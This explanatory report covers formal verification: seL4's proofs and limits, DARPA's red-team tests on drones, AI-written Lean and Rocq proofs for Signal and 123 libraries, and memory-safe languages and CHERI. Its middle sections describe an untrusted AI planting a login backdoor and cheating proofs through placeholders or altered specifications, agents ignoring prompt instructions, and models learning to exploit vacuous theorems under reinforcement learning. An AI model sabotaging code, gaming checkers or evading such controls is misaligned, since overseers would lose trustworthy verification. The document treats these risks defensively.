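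Klein (2009) presented this as the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes. Tests had found 16 bugs in the C code before the proof of that layer began, and the proof turned up another 144.

Much of the proof work goes into invariants, which are facts like $0 \le c \le N$ that must hold before and after every system call. One of seL4's invariants is that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. Every operation in the kernel must preserve each new invariant, so a small change in one place can require new proofs in many others.

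C code has to be compiled before a processor can run it, and a compiler can mistranslate it. In 2026 the seL4 developers had to work around a compiler error in the routine that programs call to give up their turn on the processor. For some processors, a tool works out what the kernel's compiled instructions do and proves that they behave as the C code does. Heiser (2026) notes that this takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base. *The Proof* and later papers, including *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues), extend the proofs in the other direction, to theorems about security.

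### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel could match its specification and still be insecure if the specification let one program read another's memory. The team therefore proved security theorems about the specification. The theorems start from a policy that lists what each program may read or change, and they apply only if whoever set up the system granted permissions that match the policy.

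The integrity theorem states that, whatever system calls a program makes, the kernel changes only what the policy lets that program change. The C code makes only changes that the specification allows, so the theorem holds for the code too.

Confidentiality takes more care to define. Suppose the radio program holds a key that must not reach the camera program. Imagine two copies of the machine that are identical except for the key. If everything the camera program can observe is the same on both, for every pair of keys and every sequence of system calls, then no information about the key can reach it through the kernel.

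Even if the specification has this property, refinement alone doesn't guarantee that the code does. If a specification allowed the kernel to give a program any free page of memory, a kernel that chose an even-numbered page when the key's first bit was 0, and an odd-numbered page otherwise, would satisfy the specification but leak that bit. The seL4 team removed such choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

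The theorem has two practical limits. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, it applies only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel runs on a fixed schedule. It also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long its own operations take. In June 2026, Sison was still working on the proofs for a defence against such leaks (*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*).

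### The cost, and which processors the proofs cover

According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The group verified 7,500 of them with a proof of about 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The group puts the total, including design and implementation, at 25 person-years.

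That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C, and fewer than two verified lines per person per working day. At the same rate, 40 million lines of Linux would take over 100,000 person-years. The true figure would probably be worse, because Linux's authors never arranged it to make proofs easy. (AI may change these costs a great deal, as the section on AI-written proofs explains.)

Each type of processor the kernel runs on also needs its own version of the proofs, because the code that manages memory differs. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and its 2026 announcement, *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, with Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

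| Processor | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 32-bit Arm, running virtual machines | proved | not yet | not yet |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | proved | not yet |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved, except a shortcut for common messages | proved | proved |
| 64-bit x86 | proved, except a shortcut for common messages | not yet | not yet |

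In the table, x86, the type of processor in most servers, has the weakest proofs. Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the verification work, has also verified the C code of a version for real-time systems, but so far only on RISC-V. No proof covers a kernel that runs on several processor cores at once.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as its manual describes. They also assume that the kernel's startup code, its handwritten assembly code, and its handling of the processor's caches are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that people have thoroughly reviewed these three parts of the kernel, which is the kind of assurance ordinary software gets.

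The kernel's memory protection also doesn't apply to devices such as network cards, which can copy data straight into memory without going through the processor. An attacker who controls a card's driver might tell the card to overwrite the kernel. Many machines have a unit that restricts which addresses a device can reach, but no verified configuration covers it, so the designer has to keep such devices away from untrusted programs or rely on unproved code.

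Finally, somebody has to set the permissions correctly. If they give the camera program write access to the autopilot's memory, seL4 will let it write there. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified system, because the user may have picked an unverified configuration or set it up badly. For some configurations, a program sets the permissions at start-up from a written description, and there is a proof that the result matches the description.

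The record since 2009 fits this division closely. By the seL4 Foundation's own count, nobody has found a case in which verified code departed from its specification, but defects have turned up in every class of unverified code. The unverified configurations are a useful comparison because they come from the same project and are written in the same careful style. They have fewer bugs than normal software, but still have some. CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, provides similar evidence. Researchers tested it for six years of processor time and found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

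The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a serious flaw that the kernel's proofs did not rule out because they assumed that cache handling was correct. On 32-bit Arm processors, a program could map a page of memory and then remove the table that the mapping depended on. The permission for the page still recorded the mapping. If the program then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel used an address that was no longer mapped, and the whole system crashed. The flaw was in every earlier version, including verified ones. To exploit it, an attacker needed permissions that the standard tools for building seL4 systems don't give to programs.

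The same release fixed a bug in unverified x86 code that allowed an escape from a virtual machine. A malicious guest, with help from the program that manages it, could make the kernel jump to an address chosen by the attacker and run the attacker's code with full privileges. Proofs in progress exposed several of the other faults fixed in that release.

### The quadcopter and the helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. The aircraft included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired professional hackers as a red team to attack the aircraft before and after engineers rebuilt their software.

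The red team could take over the original version of the quadcopter remotely, and in 2013 it got far enough into the original Little Bird's systems that it could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

Engineers rewrote the quadcopter's flight software in a language that rules out memory errors, protected its radio commands, and added the seL4 kernel. The red team then had the source code and still found no way to take control of the quadcopter.

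Little Bird has one computer that flies the aircraft and another, the mission computer, that communicates with the ground and sends navigation commands to the first. Engineers put seL4 on the mission computer. They kept much of the old software but moved the parts they trusted least, such as the camera software and its copy of Linux, into a separate virtual machine with few permissions.

In the summer of 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack this version. DARPA gave the team control of the camera's virtual machine at the start, as though it had already broken in. The team tried to reach the rest of the mission computer from there and interfere with the flight, but failed. In 2017 Boeing flew the helicopter in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while an attack ran from the camera software and an infected memory stick. The attack compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying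 safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to "steal this drone." Heiser (2022), one of seL4's creators, reports that every attack failed.

All these attackers were human and had days or weeks, so their failure is only weak evidence about what a thousand AI agents could do in a year. The integrity theorem is a better reason to expect other attackers to fail. It applies to anyone confined to the camera's virtual machine, however long they try, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold for the version on board.

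The exercise did not cover radio jamming, false satellite-navigation signals or tampered chips, all of which can endanger a helicopter even if its kernel has no faults. Isolation also doesn't ensure that a program's output is true. A hijacked camera program that can't touch the autopilot can still send false pictures to the ground crew, who might then order the helicopter to the wrong place.

### AI and verified kernels in 2026

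Later in 2026, Anthropic reported several issues to the seL4 developers, who fixed them in version 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the company and says the release strengthened only code that the proofs don't cover, namely unverified configurations and the unproved parts of verified ones. The earlier faults were in such code too. *seL4 News* doesn't mention whether a person or an AI model found the issues, or how hard anyone searched the proved code.

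OpenAI's agents found about one exploitable flaw per 3,000 lines in the Linux code they audited. At that rate, seL4's 10,000 verified lines would contain about three. This rough comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the proof, since a small and carefully written kernel would have fewer flaws than Linux even without one.

Cloud companies face the same problem. They rent out virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor separates customers who share a physical computer. If the hypervisor relies on an ordinary kernel, a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that in October 2026 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo and his team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped from a virtual machine run by Firecracker, software that Amazon developed, and took full control of the host computer.

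The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, not in Firecracker or Linux's own virtual-machine code. A guest could alter a packet's header after the kernel had checked it. The kernel then copied 60 bytes from a buffer that held 28 and sent out 32 bytes of other memory. The team had run Firecracker without the wrapper that normally limits the damage, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) said the flaw did not affect its cloud services.

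AWS has been moving towards proof with its Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust program that takes over from the rest of the hypervisor the job of keeping virtual machines separate. According to AWS's announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the program controls the tables that decide which real memory each virtual machine can reach. AWS designed it for verification from the start and used Isabelle, as the seL4 team did. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in that announcement to 330,000 in slides from June 2026.

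In those slides, AWS (2026) claims that the engine has no memory errors, never halts on an internal error, and allows no unauthorised flow of information between virtual machines. AWS now runs it on all cloud machines that use its Graviton5 processor. AI companies have not publicised any attack on the engine, successful or not, so outsiders cannot yet compare its record with seL4's. For now the evidence is AWS's own proof, which depends on the hardware, as seL4's does.

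Neutrality, a European company, is building a hosting platform called Atoll on seL4 and extending the kernel's proofs to cover it. Mathieu Mirmont, an engineer at Neutrality, found a way to crash seL4 through its unverified support for virtual machines on x86. The flaw had been there since version 4.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).

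## Proofs written by AI: the Signal protocol and 123 open-source libraries

Few software projects can put in the roughly 20 person-years of work that seL4's proof took. In October and November 2026, two AI companies announced that their models had written machine-checked proofs about widely used software. Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code that encrypts Signal messages. Anthropic's Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries do not crash.

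Language models make mistakes, and a model that an attacker has tampered with might cheat. Formal proof can tolerate both, because a separate program checks every step.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that $2^{67}-1$ is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He later said that finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes without trusting Cole, because wrong factors would give the wrong product no matter who supplied them.

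A formal proof does the same for more complicated claims. The author writes out every step, and each one has to be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a rule on a fixed list. One such rule allows the author to conclude $B$ from $A$ together with "$A$ implies $B$". The proof checker goes through the steps in order and rejects the proof at the first one that breaks the rules. In Lean and Rocq, a small core program does this job. (It is called the kernel, but it has nothing to do with an operating system's kernel.)

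A checker is sound if its rules never lead from true statements to a false one. Then every step of an accepted proof is true, by induction, including the last step, which is the theorem. For a theorem $T$ and a proposed proof $\pi$:

$$\text{for every } \pi:\quad \text{if the checker accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } T, \text{ then } T \text{ is true.}$$

This is the kind of guarantee described at the start, with the proof's author as the attacker and $\varepsilon = 0$. A more able author can find proofs that others would miss, but can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. Repeated attempts greatly help an intruder against a network, but they do no harm here, because a valid proof is just as good if the agent submitted ten thousand broken ones first.

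The checker doesn't have to determine on its own whether a program is correct, which no program can do in every case. People still have to judge whether $T$ was worth proving, because the checker can't.

### Sabotaged code

Suppose an untrusted AI writes a login function and a proof that it meets its specification, which requires the function to accept a password exactly when it matches the one on file. The AI secretly adds a master password that opens every account. It would then have to prove that the master password matches every user's own, which is false. No valid proof exists, so the people in charge can reject the code without finding or even suspecting the back door.

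The word "exactly" in that specification means that the function must accept every correct password and reject every incorrect one. If the specification contains only the first requirement, the function with the back door satisfies it, and the AI can supply a valid proof. Someone other than the untrusted author must therefore write or review the specification. Even the full version doesn't cover how long the function takes, so a saboteur could still leak part of the password through timing.

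A dishonest author could also cheat without changing the specification, by misusing convenience features of the proof language. Lean, for example, lets people mark an unfinished step with a placeholder and carry on. It also lets them tell the compiler to run different code from the code that the theorem describes. *Maestro* (2026), a system in which several agents write Lean proofs together, instructs its code-writing agent not to use either feature and not to change the specification or the theorem.

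AISI's runaway agents showed that an agent may not follow the instructions in its prompt. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes stricter controls. The agent works in a sandbox, and afterwards a separate program lists every axiom the proof depends on, which exposes any placeholder. A fresh reviewer then examines the accepted proof, because Lean can accept a proof even if the agent has changed the statement it was meant to prove.

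### The proofs about Signal

Signal's encryption protocol also protects messages in WhatsApp and Google Messages. DeepMind worked on a version of libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, compiled for Linux on 64-bit Arm processors. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model first defined in Lean what each processor instruction does and how memory and Linux system calls behave. The team and its agents then wrote specifications for libsignal's cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean cover the mathematical reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect the specification to the compiled program, instruction by instruction.

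As with seL4's machine-code proofs, readers don't have to trust the compiler. The work also goes well beyond earlier studies of the protocol's design, because code can have a flaw even when a model of its design is secure. One of those studies, Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* (February 2026), reported verifying a model of an older version of the protocol in minutes and noted that similar tools could already do this ten years earlier.

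The protocol has two main parts. The first, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline, using keys that the absent person has left on a server. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the key during the conversation. In simplified form, each phone computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function $f$ and deletes the old key:

$$k_{i+1} = f(k_i).$$

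A thief who copies $k_i$ can't run $f$ backwards to read earlier messages, but could run it forwards to read all the later ones. So the phones occasionally agree on a fresh secret $s$ and use $f(k_i, s)$ instead. A thief who no longer has access to either phone doesn't know $s$ and can't compute the keys that follow.

DeepMind's theorems cover confidentiality, authentication and the protection of messages sent before and after a temporary compromise, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. An intruder who keeps access to the phone can still read every message, because the phone has to decrypt messages to display them.

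The work took four weeks, and human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents also audited the finished proof and flagged 1% of the code for human review. They wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, averaging more per day than the seL4 team wrote for its whole kernel. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, a summary by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), gives "over three million lines", which would still be about half a seL4 proof a day. But line counts are a poor measure of progress, since there is little pressure to keep machine-written proofs short. DeepMind also built on the Signal Foundation's earlier verification of parts of the code and has not disclosed the project's cost, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

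The agents found no new vulnerabilities, which could mean that the code is good or that the specification was too weak to rule anything out. To find out which, the researchers put two long-fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. That is better evidence than a failed attempt to prove it secure, which might only mean that the agents stopped too soon. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

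### What the Signal proofs take for granted

According to Libnanews, the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust. That is more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel.

The proofs assume that each underlying cipher does what it is supposed to do. If someone broke both the lattice scheme and the elliptic-curve scheme that PQXDH combines, they could read the messages even though the theorems would still be true. PQXDH still relies on the older elliptic-curve mathematics alone to confirm who is at the other end, so a large quantum computer would threaten that check first.

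One of those components comes from Cryspen, a firm whose verified code is in dispute. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that Signal's post-quantum ratchet uses ML-KEM from the firm's libcrux library. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries, and accused Cryspen of blocking Symbolic Software's account and closing its proposed fixes. Cryspen published a long reply on the strengths and limits of formal verification. The dispute doesn't show that Signal's copy has a flaw, but it gives readers a reason to want to know which components DeepMind proved correct and which it assumed were correct.

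The proofs also cover only the library. Tom's Hardware notes that they probably wouldn't catch extra code in the app that copied the user's messages. Andronick warned that downloading seL4 doesn't guarantee a verified system. The same is true for Signal's users, since most of them run a build and an operating system that the proofs don't cover. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) extends verification to models of the Signal and WhatsApp apps, but a model can differ from the program on the phone.

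### The proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem proved a simpler property of much more software. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library's functions. RBC-Ukraine, citing Interesting Engineering, reports that Claude turned these tests into specifications. Each specification states that an entry point does not crash on any input that meets certain conditions.

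Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points in the 123 libraries. Rocq checked the proofs, which are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. When a proof failed because of a bug in the library, Claude could fix the code and prove the new version.

The project uncovered hundreds of hidden defects, according to RBC-Ukraine. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and let the program write outside its memory. Triggering another bug, in an image decoder, required an input of about 64 megabytes and over two gigabytes of memory. Fuzzers rarely try files that large because they depend on running many small tests quickly. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and a logic error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files.

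"Does not crash" is a modest claim, since a decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. It is still useful, because attackers often take over machines through the kind of memory error that also causes crashes. Anthropic limits the guarantees to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof. They cover single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file (static linking) and run in a mathematical model of Linux. A proof about the RISC-V version of a program doesn't carry over to the Arm and x86 versions that most phones and PCs use.

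Other projects suggest that the time AI saves varies a great deal. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, but the agents had a finished proof to follow. In slides from June, Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about the part of the Move programming language that controls access to memory. The proof took 27 working days, only about four times faster than the five to six months estimated without AI.

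### Specifications that leave out the attack

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that when a Wi-Fi device and an access point agree on a key, the procedure they use keeps the key secret and confirms that both sides know it. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that worked against practically every Wi-Fi device of the time, even though the proof was correct.

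The procedure has four messages. When the device receives the third, it installs the key, sets its packet counter to the starting value and replies with the fourth. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again, and the device reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message.

Wi-Fi encryption combines the key and the counter to produce a stream of random-looking bits, which it adds to the data much as in a one-time pad. After the reset, the device produces the same streams again, and the attacker can subtract one packet from another, as the Venona codebreakers did with telegrams. The attacker never learns the key, so the 2005 theorem still holds. The proof did not model the moment when a device installs the key, and the theorem did not state that a device must never use the same key and counter value twice.

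Some versions of Linux and Android were even more vulnerable. They wiped the key from memory after first installing it, so the second time they installed a key of all zeros.

The theorem was already true, so a more able prover would not have helped. Someone had to notice that the theorem wasn't enough to guarantee security. The repair was then simple, because a device only has to avoid reinstalling a key it is already using.

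### Theorems that are true for the wrong reason

If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, an AI could satisfy it with a program that always returns an empty list. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other. Most theorems about programs have the form "for every input $x$, if $P(x)$ then $Q(x)$". If $P$ requires the key to be shorter than 16 bytes and also longer than 32, no input meets it, and the theorem holds for any $Q$. The checker correctly accepts the proof. In a long specification, the contradictory conditions may be hundreds of lines apart.

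*Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) describes an error in an AI-written version of a key-exchange protocol. The protocol computed the shared key from Alice's and Bob's secret strings, although neither of them had access to both. One could still prove theorems about the key, even though Alice and Bob could never have computed it. A review caught the error, which Lean could not have detected.

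Training may make such cases more common. As Metz describes in the New York Times, AI systems learn to write better Lean by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. If developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its work, exploiting an empty condition earns the same reward as finding a difficult proof and is easier, so a model could learn to do it without any malice. Reviewers can guard against this by demanding a concrete input that meets all the conditions, and by checking that the proof fails for programs they know to be wrong.

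### Flaws in checkers and runtimes

Everything said so far about dishonest authors assumes a sound checker, but checkers have bugs. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, as Rocq was then called. One false theorem is enough to prove anything, so an author who can use such a bug to get the checker to accept $0 = 1$ can also "prove" that a sabotaged program is safe.

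Such bugs hardly mattered when people wrote the proofs, since few wanted to cheat. Attackers with AI agents could search a checker for them as systematically as they search Linux. A small kernel leaves less code to search, and using several independent checkers helps further because an invalid proof then has to pass all of them. The Lean FRO slides report that independently written kernels for Lean have exposed bugs in each other. Independent kernels can still share a flaw if their programmers misread the same rule.

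Such searches have already found flaws in less rigorous checkers. Linux's eBPF system runs small programs inside the kernel after a component called the verifier has accepted them as safe. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers using Anthropic's models found unknown bugs in that verifier and in the Rust compiler, which programmers rely on to reject unsafe code. The eBPF verifier is large and complicated because it tries to work out whether each program is safe. *Keel* (2026) presents an alternative in which each program comes with a proof of its safety, and Linux only has to check the proof, using a checker that is itself verified. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this idea, called proof-carrying code, in 1996, when writing the proofs was too laborious for most programmers.

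A proved program may also depend on a runtime, the support code that manages its memory while it runs. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip, a compression library that other AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. The agent found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found one in Lean's runtime. When a program tried to create an extremely large array, the calculated size wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write data past the end of the array. The agent also crashed the library's archive reader, for which nobody had written a proof.

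libsignal does not run on Lean's runtime, so a flaw like this could not affect it directly. For a proof about a virtual machine that executes RISC-V programs, the Ethereum Foundation lists what readers still have to trust. The list includes the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translated that description and the program into Lean, the theorem statements and their axioms, and Lean's runtime if Lean executes the program.

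### Unproved code around the proof

Two older studies show where verified software tends to fail. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They read the code and tested it, partly by disturbing the network and the files the systems relied on. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work.

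Eleven of these bugs were in the code that connects the proved part to the operating system. In one system, an oversized message could crash a server, and a crash at the wrong moment while saving data could lose some of it. Three bugs were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. One of the tool bugs could cause an incorrect program to be approved if the check was interrupted. The researchers looked specifically for errors in the proved protocols and found none.

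The second study is the test of CompCert mentioned in the section on seL4. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran every compiled version and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler had probably mistranslated the program. In three years they reported over 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated at least one valid program.

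CompCert's few errors were outside what its proof covered. Some came from the unverified part that first reads the C code. Others happened because the proof's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have. DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines include a similar description of Arm processors, and AI agents wrote its first draft.

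Both studies concern software that people proved by hand, and neither shows how often AI-written specifications are wrong. But they do suggest where to test, since an attacker facing a verified system would probably do best to ignore the proved code and start with the code that reads files, communicates over the network or restarts the system after a crash.

### Deciding what to prove

Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the verification start-up &Truth, told Metz that the methods behind AI's recent mathematical results can also be applied to software. Metz adds that software is much messier than mathematics, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use an application.

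DeepMind's researchers largely agree. In their paper, which Tom's Hardware quotes, they write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. They also found that writing specifications against real code tested the published descriptions of the protocol. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, according to *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* in The Indian Express.

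An experiment by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know which property to check. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs in four libraries by trying to argue, in ordinary prose, that the code was correct. It found eight when given only the source code, and all 21 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow. The rules came from people who already knew about the bugs, so they matched the bugs unusually well, and nobody will have such a list for new code.

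The toolmakers' most practical reply is to narrow the task. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes Microsoft's work on its SymCrypt library, which includes proofs for ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3. Public standards define precisely what both must compute, so the team did not have to guess what users want. Cryspen helped Signal's engineers write models of their new ratchet while they were still designing it. The engineers then maintained the models themselves, and a computer now rechecks them as the project changes.

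## Memory-safe languages and the CHERI processor

The FFmpeg bug, the flaw in Lean's runtime and the Firecracker escape each involved a program reading or writing memory outside the object it was working on. *Verified Security for the Morello Capability-enhanced Prototype Arm Architecture* (Bauereiss, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) reports that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's security updates fix and about 70% of the serious bugs in Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser. A programming language or a processor can enforce memory safety in every program, even one with other bugs, so nobody has to prove a whole program correct to get rid of these errors.

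### How a memory error gives an attacker control

Suppose a program keeps two items next to each other in memory:

```
name    = 8 bytes
on_exit = address of the code to run when the visitor leaves

copy all of the visitor's input into name
jump to the address in on_exit
```

In C, the copy continues until the input ends, whatever the size of `name`. If a visitor types 16 bytes, the first eight fill `name` and the other eight replace the address in `on_exit`. The program then jumps to an address the visitor chose.

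An attacker can also use a data-only attack, which doesn't need to change an address. If the next item in memory recorded whether the visitor was an administrator, changing one byte would be enough to gain administrator access, and the program would carry on as usual.

The second kind of error is called use after free. Programs reserve memory when they need it and free it afterwards so that other parts can use it:

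```
session = reserve 16 bytes   (holds the address of the logout code)
free session
note = reserve 16 bytes      (gets the same memory)
copy 16 bytes of the visitor's input into note
jump to the address in session
```

Here the input fits exactly, so a length check would pass. The mistake is in the last line, which uses `session` after the program has freed it. By then the memory contains the visitor's text, so the visitor again chooses where the program jumps.

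### Fixing one bug or removing the whole class

A programmer could fix the first example by adding a length check, but any other unchecked copies in the code would remain. Google's Project Zero team catalogued more than two dozen flaws in the Exynos modem software used in Pixel phones, 18 of them severe. According to Jacobs, in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks*, patching those flaws did not change the underlying risk.

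If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and its developers fix 95, an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five has a 67% chance of finding at least one. A language rule that makes such flaws impossible applies to all 100 and to future code.

Fixing bugs one at a time gradually makes old code safer. Google found that code has fewer flaws per line as it ages, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*. Android could therefore become much safer without a complete rewrite, as long as most new code was in memory-safe languages.

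### How Rust prevents memory errors

Many languages, including Java and Python, prevent use after free with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing in the program refers to it. This can cause short pauses, which a phone's modem can't tolerate. Rust avoids these pauses by checking most memory-safety rules before the program runs.

In Rust, each piece of memory is owned by one variable and is freed when that variable goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the memory through references, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference could outlast the owner. The compiler would reject the second example because of its last line. At any one time, Rust also allows either several references that only read the memory or a single one that can change it, so one part of a program can't move a list while another is still reading it.

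The compiler usually can't know how long a visitor's input will be, so for cases like the first example, Rust adds a bounds check that runs with the program and stops it before it writes past the end. The visitor might still crash the program, but can't take it over this way.

These guarantees don't cover code marked as `unsafe`. Programmers need such code to control hardware, for example, or to call a library written in C, which Rust doesn't check. The compiler is also part of the trusted computing base, and the researchers who searched it using Anthropic's models found bugs.

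*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw in unsafe Rust code that Google nearly released in Android in 2025. CrabbyAVIF, an image library, could write past the end of a buffer. Android's memory allocator, the code that reserves and frees memory, had put an inaccessible region next to the buffer, so the program crashed instead of overwriting other data. Google fixed the flaw before any public release.

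### Google's figures for Android

Memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025. Google's data cover changes by its own and outside developers in C, C++, Java, Kotlin and Rust, up to about two months before the end of the year. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Vander Stoep counted one flaw, the one in CrabbyAVIF, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about 1.1 per million lines, is some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

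The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat. Android's Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The C and C++ figure may also overrepresent error-prone code, since Google (2022) gave media software as an example of components with more than one flaw per thousand lines. AI agents would probably find more flaws in the Rust code if they searched it thoroughly, but they would have to find about 5,000 to match the C and C++ rate.

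About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory flaws. Vander Stoep suggests that programmers keep unsafe code in small, separate pieces and review it more carefully.

Google has also found that its developers spend about 25% less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. Rewriting software is still expensive. For the Pixel 10's modem, Google replaced only the part that reads replies from DNS, the internet's address directory, and left decades of C and C++ code in place.

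### CHERI's pointers

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts the checks in the processor, so they also protect programs written in C. Suppose `name` occupies addresses 1000 to 1007 and `on_exit` begins at 1008.

An ordinary pointer to `name` is only the number 1000. CHERI replaces it with a hardware capability, which contains the address 1000, the bounds 1000 to 1007, and permissions, such as whether the program may read or write there. The processor checks the bounds and permissions every time the program uses the pointer. When the copy reaches the ninth byte, the processor stops the program before the byte at address 1008 changes.

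An attacker might try to get around this by writing the bits of a fake capability into memory. To prevent that, CHERI keeps a hidden tag bit for every 16 bytes of memory, and programs can't write to the tag directly. Storing a genuine capability keeps the tag set, but writing ordinary data over any part of it clears the tag. If the program then tries to use those bits as a pointer, the processor stops it.

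Software can make new capabilities only by narrowing existing ones. A program with the capability for addresses 1000 to 1007 could make one for 1000 to 1003, or one that allows only reading, but never one that reaches 1008. The operating system starts with capabilities for all of the machine's memory and gives each program a narrower set. The program's compiler and allocator narrow these further for each object.

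This protection depends on where the software sets the bounds. By default, CHERI's C compilers put them around a whole record rather than each field, so an overflow from one field into the next can go undetected. The processor can express only certain bounds for large objects, so the allocator has to leave extra space around those objects. *Picking a CHERI Allocator* (2023) tested several allocators with attacks and found that some undermine the protection programmers might expect.

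Bounds also don't stop use after free, as *A Formal CHERI-C Semantics for Verification* (2022) points out. In the second example, `session` still has a valid capability for its old memory. The usual remedy is revocation, in which the system sets freed memory aside, searches for capabilities that still point to it, and clears their tags before reusing the memory. The search is reliable because the tags show exactly which data are pointers.

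### What the proofs about Morello cover

Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, built a CHERI prototype called Morello. Bauereiss and colleagues proved that Morello's instruction set follows the narrowing rule, meaning that no sequence of ordinary instructions can increase the set of capabilities available to a program. The proof covers any code an attacker might run, until control passes to another protected part of the system.

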